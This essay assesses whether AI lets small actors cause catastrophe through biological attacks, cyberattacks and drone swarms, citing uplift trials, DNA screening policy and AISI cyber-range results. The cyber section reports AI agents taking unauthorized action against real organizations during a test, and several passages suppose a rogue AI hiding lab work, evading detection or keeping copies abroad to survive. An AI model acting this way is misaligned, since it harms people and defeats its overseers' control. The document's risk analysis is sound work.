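Biology is the usual example of a small actor's advantage because a contagious disease spreads on its own. Someone who wants to blow up twice as many buildings needs about twice as many bombs. But if each person who catches a disease infects two others, one case leads to more than a billion new cases in the thirtieth round of infection, and the attacker has to cause only the first. Ordinary vaccines don't spread this way. Every dose has to be made, shipped and given to someone willing to take it, so the cost of vaccination grows with the number of people it protects.

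Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), describes an asymmetry between attack and defense. Defenders have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across huge numbers of people, and unless they are extremely fast, the disease will do much of its damage before they can respond. Amodei thinks new technology might eventually shift the balance toward defenders, but expects prevention to be the main protection until then. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes an analysis by the research organization RAND that also found a distinct advantage for offense. Defenders still have better access to resources, but that may soon change as the technology becomes easier to get.

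The asymmetry applies only once a dangerous disease is spreading. Before that, the attacker has the harder job of secretly obtaining a pathogen that both spreads well and kills many of the people it infects.

### Why past attacks killed so few people

In the early 1990s, before its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and the toxin that causes botulism. It had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but these attempts caused no known deaths. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory, who died before any trial.

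The cult wanted mass death but lacked the skill to cause it. The FBI's suspect was skilled enough, but anthrax almost never spreads from person to person, so the letters harmed only people exposed to the spores. According to Amodei, attackers like these did not use contagious agents because even they could not make or obtain one. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies pandemic risks, told TIME in *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* that a lack of expertise was a major reason past attempts failed.

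Few people have both the skill and the motive to cause a pandemic. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim says the first question about terrorism should be "why there is so little of it", and answers that most people don't want to do it. Amodei thinks a trained virologist is unlikely to have the motive, but fears that AI will give the same ability to a disturbed loner who does. He thinks the best objection is that such people might still not choose biology, because an attack could take months of patient work, might infect the attacker, and is a poor way to harm particular people. But he considers this flimsy protection, because some terrorists plan for years and only one has to succeed.

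The historical record is therefore good evidence that biological attacks are difficult without expert help. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if many people had that help, because there have been few serious attempts and none of them used a disease that spreads easily.

Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* uses arithmetic to explain why a biological weapon is difficult to make. Many steps must succeed in sequence. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 percent chance of working, the whole plan works less than 1 percent of the time. Olvera expects AI to help mainly with research and planning, which would leave the physical steps as hard as before. If AI raised the chance of success to 90 percent for three of the seven steps, the plan would still work less than 5 percent of the time. But if AI raised all seven to 90 percent, the plan would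 work 48 percent of the time. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends on AI not making most of the difficult steps much easier.

### Answering questions and doing the work

AI models already do better than experts on written tests of laboratory problems. In April 2025, TIME reported that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers working out what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent. By May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55 to 61 percent, about as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 48 to 61 percent for 13 models on a second test, which covers laboratory work with human pathogens. A score of 31 percent on that test would beat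 the median expert.

These tests measure what the AI knows, which may differ from what a person can do with it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues had 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments work on a range of problems on a computer. Some had AI and others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Results from experts who had the internet but no AI were available for four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better on three. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

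The AI models often did even better alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, novices with AI scored 28 percent, about half what the latest models score on their own. This suggests that people were not making full use of the models' abilities, although the novices used older models.

Working in a laboratory is harder. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless one. A random half had the best models available in mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

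| Task | Without AI | Novices with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology questions | 22% (experts) | 28% | 55–61% (2026 models) |
| Core laboratory tasks | 6.6% (novices) | 5.2% | Not tested |

Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted in a survey that 27 percent of the people with AI and 12 percent of those without it would finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy sample looks like or how to handle it.

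AI may still have helped people in the trial. People with AI were more likely to get through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of those without AI. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, four times as many as this one had.

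What to expect from newer models depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI and found that flawed plans were another. The original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had planned one of the tasks correctly and that only 12 of them, or 21 percent, had then carried it out. The notebooks showed that only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the AI.

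Lack of skill was still a serious obstacle, since more than half of the people with a workable plan failed. But bad advice is easier to fix than inexperience. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and that the older models coped much worse with badly written questions, which novices tend to ask. If the trial were repeated with current models, the benefit could well be larger.

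Even a large benefit in such a trial would not show that a novice could make a weapon. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to find the materials and a place to work, produce something far more dangerous than a harmless virus, and spread it.

### What developers and governments have found

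AI companies began to treat the danger as real in 2025. Anthropic's measurements that year suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, and Amodei says this is why the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. In early 2026 he thought models without safeguards might soon be able to guide someone with a science or engineering degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. OpenAI first applied its "High" rating for biological capability to ChatGPT agent, which it released in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

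Anthropic's estimate is less at odds with the laboratory trial than it seems. The trial's range includes a doubling but not quite a tripling, and the trial covered only hands-on work by novices. The companies' decisions were also precautions. According to Hindustan Times, the leading developers could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

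Outside researchers have reported similar findings about knowledge. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write laboratory instructions for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material. The same month, two RAND scientists showed that commercial models could help with a particularly difficult stage of such work, according to Hindustan Times. But Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the newspaper that making a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

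A multiplier such as "doubling" also says little about the danger without a starting point. Suppose AI triples a novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, and doubles a trained biologist's from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. The biologist's relative gain is smaller, but the added chance of success is 1 in 100, which is 500 times the novice's 2 in 100,000. Trials with novices can help estimate how many more people could attempt an attack, but they can't show how much AI would help someone who already knows how to work in a laboratory.

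### An AI with access to a laboratory

The trial with novices is an even poorer guide to what a capable AI could do by itself, because a rogue AI would not have to explain each step to a beginner and could use robots or skilled people. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on practical molecular biology tasks and found that they matched or exceeded human experts. The researchers checked one task by having a laboratory robot run code written by an AI. According to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*, OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 percent.

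Such results weaken the argument that AI will always be unable to do physical laboratory work, but they don't show that an AI could do it in secret. People supplied and maintained the robotic laboratory, and they knew what it was for. A rogue AI would have to break into such a laboratory, rent time in one under a pretext or hire people who didn't ask questions, and its orders would leave records. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, buying materials for one or releasing a pathogen.

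If a rogue AI did get access, the fear of infection that probably puts off some human attackers would not put it off.

### Preventing an attack

Because defenders do badly once a disease is spreading, they put much of their effort into stopping attackers earlier. AI developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block answers to them. Amodei says Anthropic's filters are generally very robust but account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. He worries that competitors will leave filters out to save money, since no law requires them. Filters also do little to protect open-weight models, because users can remove them.

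Another opportunity to stop an attack comes when someone orders genetic material. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known pathogens and check who the customer is. This process, called synthesis screening, could stop a human group or an AI however good its plans were, but it has been unreliable so far. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes how the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in June 2026 in calling for a law requiring screening.

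A US policy of November 5, 2026 requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which have to screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorized. But the policy won't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover laboratories, companies or individuals that use private money. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and only Congress can extend the requirements to the private market.

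Screening also depends on other countries. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that a single unregulated supplier could defeat the screening system for everyone. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign companies may adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers.

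*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030 that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and customers, and that 90 percent recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 percent screened and nine in ten of those caught a particular order, the other 28 percent of all suppliers would still fill it. Screening at that level would stop many careless attackers, but a determined one could keep looking for a supplier. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers are lax. Reporting suspicious orders to the police would help too, because each failed attempt would give the police a chance to find the attacker.

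### Slowing an outbreak

Once a disease is spreading, defenders need to detect it early, slow it down and develop a vaccine before most people catch it. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19, and British regulators authorized the first fully tested vaccine about eleven months later. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to cut that time to 100 days.

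How much a faster vaccine helps depends on how fast the disease is spreading. Suppose doctors detect an outbreak when 1,000 people have caught it, and the total then doubles at regular intervals.

| Time for cases to double | Cases after 100 days | Cases after 330 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One week | 20 million | Most of the world |
| Two weeks | 140,000 | Most of the world |
| One month | 10,000 | 2 million |

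The table shows why defenders can't rely on vaccines alone, although real outbreaks slow as people become immune or avoid one another. If cases doubled every week, about 20 million people would have caught the disease by the time a 100-day vaccine was ready, and manufacturers would still have billions of doses to make. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling to once a month, there would be only 10,000 cases by then. Detecting the outbreak at 100 cases instead of 1,000 would cut every figure for the first 100 days by a factor of ten.

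Protective equipment and air disinfection also work against new diseases. Good masks keep out many kinds of airborne germs, and far-ultraviolet lamps can kill germs in the air of an occupied room. Neither protects most people much today. Hospitals in many countries ran short of masks in early 2020, and far-ultraviolet lamps are still rare in ordinary buildings. Amodei lists them among the technologies that need more research and investment. Early detection is further along, since many countries began testing sewage for viruses during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a program that looks for a known virus may miss a new one.

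Governments and AI companies have started to spend more on these defenses. The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Its first priorities are earlier detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program gives approved developers and governments access to GPT-Rosalind, an AI model for biological research. The first users include CEPI, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and a company that screens DNA orders. OpenAI says the program is meant to give defenders an advantage.

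These programs could shorten the time to a vaccine, but they mostly provide research tools. Factories still have to make the vaccine and nurses have to give it to people before it protects anyone. The same improvement in AI might help an attacker who needs only one successful release, so giving trusted defenders access puts them ahead only while attackers can't use equally good models.

Better defenses can also remove a reason not to attack. The Course Correct, a blog on catastrophic risks, imagines a poor country that has a contagious biological weapon but is afraid to use it because the disease would spread back to its own people. If a neighbor builds an impenetrable border wall, the weapon becomes safer for the country to use. This is a reason to protect everyone rather than one country, though the effect matters much less for attackers who don't mind dying.

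### A severe pandemic and the end of resistance

A catastrophic attack could kill millions of people without coming close to ending civilization. Ten million deaths would be less than 1 percent of the 1.2 billion that Bostrom counts as devastation. To reach that figure, a disease that infected half of humanity would have to kill 30 percent of those infected. Natural pandemics have rarely been so deadly. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans within a few years, but kingdoms and cities survived and continued to fight wars.

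Modern societies might be more fragile than medieval ones, because they depend on power stations, long supply chains and a few people with rare skills. If a disease killed those people or kept them at home, it could cut off food and water even in places it hadn't reached. But people now understand how infections spread, and they can isolate, work remotely and make vaccines. A government that protected even a small share of its essential workers might keep power and water running long enough for the country to recover.

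To end organized resistance, a disease would also have to reach nearly every group able to resist. Remote islands, submarines and bunkers would be hard to reach, and some people elsewhere might be immune. Some of the majority's AI systems could also keep defending survivors, as long as somebody maintained their hardware. Killing everyone would be even harder, and RAND has studied that separately.

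Mirror life may be the most serious challenge to this reassurance. The molecules in living things have a particular handedness, and scientists might one day build bacteria from their mirror images. Amodei warns that existing organisms might be unable to break these bacteria down, so they could spread without limit and, in the worst case, destroy all life on earth. Survivors in a bunker could not wait for the danger to pass. In a 2024 report, prominent scientists concluded that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "one to few decades", and Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could shorten that time. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and how they would behave is very uncertain. In July 2026 the US government prohibited research to create mirror organisms (Wain-Hobson 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*), but a rogue AI or a secret laboratory could ignore that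 policy.

A small actor could therefore much more plausibly cause a severe pandemic than one that ends all resistance. A severe pandemic requires a dangerous pathogen and a slow response. For a pandemic to end all resistance, nearly every defense would have to fail at once, and the disease would have to be far worse than any in recorded history or be caused by something like mirror life.

### What evidence would settle the question

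To find out whether a small actor could cause a severe pandemic, researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with current models and several hundred participants, including people with some training. They should use harmless organisms and have participants work on one project from start to finish. If participants using AI rarely finished even with a good laboratory and plenty of time, the danger from novices would look much smaller. In separate tests, researchers could give AI agents control of an automated laboratory and measure how often staff or monitoring systems detected a suspicious project. They could also regularly try to order disguised but harmless test sequences to learn how many DNA suppliers an attacker could still use.

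Whether a pandemic could end organized resistance depends more on the defenders. Governments could run unannounced drills to measure how long it takes to detect a new disease, how many essential workers have masks they know how to use, and how long a power grid can run with half its staff at home. Researchers could test in schools and offices how much air disinfection slows the spread of colds and influenza. If detection took only days, essential workers had protection, and cleaner air greatly reduced infections, it would be hard for even a very deadly disease to stop a society from functioning. Building mirror life to test it would create the danger, so researchers can instead study individual mirror-image molecules, which can't reproduce, and test whether immune systems and natural enzymes can deal with them.

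## Whether a small actor could cripple a society with cyberweapons

A cyberattack requires no equipment except computers, so an attacker avoids most of the obstacles that make a biological weapon hard to build. The main obstacle has been skill. An intruder has to find a flaw in the target's software, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to make the software do something its owner doesn't want), and move through the network to the important computers. Few groups without government backing could do all of this against a well-protected network, but AI can now do much of it for a few hundred dollars.

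### What AI makes cheap

In April 2026, Anthropic released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. An unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said the model could find more flaws than earlier models, with less detailed instructions. But its users still needed some expertise. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that results might depend less on fully autonomous hacking than on how well people directed the models and checked their work.

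*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well AI builds exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. In April, 21 large organizations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262 percent more. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much funding. The developers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms.

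For a small attacker, the improvement in exploits probably matters more. Anyone can read about flaws that others have found and published, and many organizations are slow to install the fixes. Turning such a flaw into a working attack used to take an expert.

AI can also work for longer without help. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated eight months. The newer rate multiplies the length by about six in a year, compared with about three at the older rate.

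### The hardest simulated network

AISI tests whether AI models can carry out whole intrusions on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's earlier range, a small and weakly defended company network, and that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

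On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research. The models had to gain administrative control of the research network without being told how, and AISI didn't deliberately leave a way in.

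| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools.

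Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they could reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers as calling this "assumed compromise", although the models still had no passwords.

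Other conditions may have made the test harder than a real attack, because real companies have employees to trick and old equipment that nobody has updated, and Zero Energy had neither. AISI considers its results a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve them.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. He also said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

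The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model succeeded in all of the short exercises on attacking networks and on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94 and 85 percent respectively for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52 percent on avoiding detection, and Sol scored 51. Astra failed to break into fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but AISI's Zero Energy test had no active defenders and the models started partly inside.

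Even a low success rate could be enough for a small group with many possible targets. At $168 each, $1 million pays for about 6,000 attempts. If only 1 percent worked, the group would get into about 60 networks for less than $17,000 each. The real number would probably be lower, because early failures would alert defenders, who could warn others.

### Why the open-weight gap is a head start

Most attackers can't use GPT-6.2 Astra the way AISI did. OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, where it can refuse requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. OpenAI reports that in tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker might still get some requests through, but a long intrusion requires many answers, and each attempt gives OpenAI another chance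 to notice.

Nobody can do this for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dangerous biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The Decoder reports that open models are also much cheaper to run.

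The gap between closed and open models is therefore roughly the time defenders have to use a new capability before everyone else gets it without restrictions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months on October 16, 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the higher October figure doesn't mean the gap has widened. Haigh expects open models as capable as Astra to appear during 2027.

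Whether half a year is enough depends on how long the slowest defender takes. Suppose defenders need one month to find a set of flaws with a new closed model, developers need two months to write the fixes, and a hospital needs four more months to install them. The hospital is then protected against those flaws after seven months, which is just in time if an open model with the same ability arrives seven months after the closed one. If the open model arrived after four months, anyone could use it to attack the hospital for three months.

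Some defenses take much longer. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes Britain's Cyber Shield, an automated defense system for the whole country, as a five-year program. Several generations of open-weight models could appear before it is finished.

The head start also does not protect against a closed model that is itself the attacker. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents a security challenge 122 times, with internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. This is some evidence that people can catch such agents, but an agent trying to avoid notice might be harder to find.

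### Project Glasswing and the shortage of fixes

Anthropic tried to lengthen defenders' head start through Project Glasswing, which gave them Mythos Preview before the public could use it. The first members included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. They could look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers had a comparable tool.

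Large companies have fixed many software flaws. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected the number of patches in its releases to keep growing for some time.

Open-source software, which anyone can use but often only a few volunteers maintain, has done worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. In an early count reported by The Next Web, people had confirmed 1,726 of the flaws it found, including 1,094 serious ones. Developers had fixed only 97 of the confirmed flaws, or about 6 percent. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies, though it still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. The published data still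 covered only a small fraction of what Anthropic had found.

If one AI model can find a flaw, a similar model can probably find it too. A backlog of more than 1,600 confirmed but unfixed flaws is therefore a rough guide to which flaws attackers might soon find with open models.

AI has also made it cheap to work backward from a published fix to an attack. In October, Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Haigh now tells organizations to fix flaws within hours rather than days.

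### What attackers have done so far

The NCSC's annual review, published on November 3, 2026, found that AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the agency observed in real attacks made a new kind of attack possible. Most successful attackers still exploited known weaknesses, such as unpatched software. The NCSC expected AI to increase attackers' speed and scale but not to change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

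Attacks have increased since then. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AI-assisted attackers have recently targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission. Another attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. Some of its services were still offline a week later. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called that attack "AI-enabled", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

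Governments are still behind most attacks on essential services. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed 75 percent were linked to states, according to Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment*. An AI model could now give a small group some of these states' skills, but not their spies, their years of preparation or a country where the police won't arrest the group's members.

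### How long the damage lasted

An attacker who breaks into a network may still be unable to stop the service it runs, and a service that stops may be back within hours. The harm from even the most serious cyberattacks on infrastructure so far has been far from decisive.

| Attack | Main disruption | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours |
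| Kyiv's power grid, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers at companies around the world | Days to months |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production in Britain and abroad | About five weeks |
| Department for Work and Pensions, 2026 | Some online services | More than a week for some |

Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid. The 2015 hackers spent months inside the electricity companies' networks before cutting the power. Workers restored it by driving to substations and operating the switches by hand, although the companies' computer systems took much longer to repair. A more automated grid might recover more slowly if its operators had no manual controls or had forgotten how to use them. The 2016 attackers used software designed for electrical equipment, and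 Joe Slowik of the security company Dragos later argued that they had tried and failed to cause lasting physical damage. When Russia wanted longer blackouts after its full-scale invasion, it relied mainly on missiles and drones.

NotPetya shows how far a cyberattack can spread. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it copied itself from one computer to the next, destroying data. Because it spread by itself, it could do far more harm than its makers could have done by attacking each victim separately. It also reached companies in Russia. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

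The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took around ten days. The attack had also destroyed all but one copy of a directory that the company needed to rebuild its network. That copy survived by luck, because a power cut had disconnected the office in Ghana where it was stored.

Even $10 billion in damage was only about one eight-thousandth of the world's output that year. An attack would have to do about 4,000 times as much damage to halve a single year's output, and Bostrom's threshold for devastation requires a fall of that size to last more than a decade. These comparisons are somewhat reassuring about attacks like NotPetya. But its makers were trying to disrupt Ukraine, and a group intent on ruin could do more damage.

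### What it would take to cripple a society

To cripple a society, an attacker would have to disable essential services faster than people could restore them. The number down at any time is roughly the number disabled each day multiplied by the days each takes to recover. Suppose a country has 1,000 power and water companies and an attacker disables ten a day. If each recovers in a week, about 70 are down at once, but if each takes two months, the total rises to about 600 and the country is in serious trouble.

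AI could let a small actor attack far more companies at once, since it could run many copies of a model. Defenders can shorten the outages with tested backups, spare equipment and manual controls. They would also have to fix the flaw the attacker used before reconnecting a system, or the attacker could disable it again.

A simultaneous attack would be much worse than a series of separate ones because victims would compete for help. If the country had 100 teams that could each restore one company a week, full recovery would take one week after an attack on 100 companies and ten weeks after an attack on all 1,000. Some recovery work also depends on the services that are down, since engineers need fuel, telephones and a way to pay suppliers.

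Physical damage would take longest to repair. In a 2007 American government test, researchers destroyed a large diesel generator using only commands from a computer. Manufacturers can take more than a year to replace a large power transformer, and few countries have many spares. An attacker who destroyed hundreds at once might cause a blackout lasting months, which would threaten food and water supplies and could kill a great many people. But nobody has done anything close to this. Grids have protective devices against such damage, their designs differ from place to place, and an attacker would have to destroy many transformers before operators disconnected the rest.

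A flaw in technology that nearly everyone uses would make a simultaneous attack easier. Encryption is the most worrying example, since banks, governments and software companies rely on it to check who is sending them instructions. According to CBS News, the US National Security Agency warned in early December 2026 that discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems that protect important information. Keeping such discoveries secret would help only until someone else made them.

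A rogue AI would also risk its own survival, because although a plague can't infect it, a national blackout would shut down the computers it ran on once their backup generators ran out of fuel. It could survive by keeping copies abroad or sparing the grids it needed, but then some of the majority's computers would keep running too.

A small actor could therefore plausibly cause serious harm with cyberweapons, such as shutting down hospitals or cutting off a city's power for days. It is much less certain that one could cripple a whole country for months, and no past attack has come close to doing so. The historical record and Tabarrok's finding that losses from hacking had stayed manageable are less reassuring than they used to be, because both come mostly from a time when skilled attackers were scarce.

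### Testing defenders and recovery

AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between Zero Energy's networks and test models from two starting points, one inside and one outside. This would correct the setup error, but the tests would still leave out the people who might stop an attack. Researchers could add a security team with its own AI and vary its size to learn how much adding defenders helps. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took more than five hours, so a team that reliably noticed intruders within two hours and could disconnect them would have stopped every run. Irregular's result suggests how much detection could matter, since an intruder with a 52 percent chance of evading each of four independent checks would evade all four only about 7 percent of the time.

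To test recovery, researchers could let an AI destroy data and damage backups on a replica of a hospital's or power company's computer systems, then measure how long the staff took to restore essential services while the AI kept attacking. The replica should include the suppliers and old equipment that real organizations depend on. Power companies could also practice running part of the grid by hand for several days.

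In the most informative version of the experiment, an AI would attack many organizations at once, and they would have to share a limited number of repair teams. If 100 organizations recovered nearly as quickly as one, even a very capable intruder would have trouble keeping a country's services down. If recovery took many times as long, and the AI could break in again before it was complete, cheap intrusion could threaten a whole society.

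## Whether drone swarms let a small force defeat a large one

Armed drones are cheap enough for a poor attacker to use by the thousand, and they can destroy ships, aircraft and power stations that cost far more. Strictly speaking, a drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements. In the mass attacks of recent wars, each drone has mostly flown its own route, but these attacks are the best evidence so far on whether numbers can make up for a lack of power.

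### The cost exchange

The usual argument for drones is that one worth thousands of dollars may destroy something worth millions, and even if it fails, the defender may spend millions to shoot it down. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that a Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies up to 2,000 kilometers and explodes on its target, costs about $35,000. About 90 percent of the Shaheds that Russia launched at Ukraine through the end of 2024 never reached their targets, so Russia paid about $350,000 for each target it struck. One interceptor for the American Patriot system costs over $3 million.

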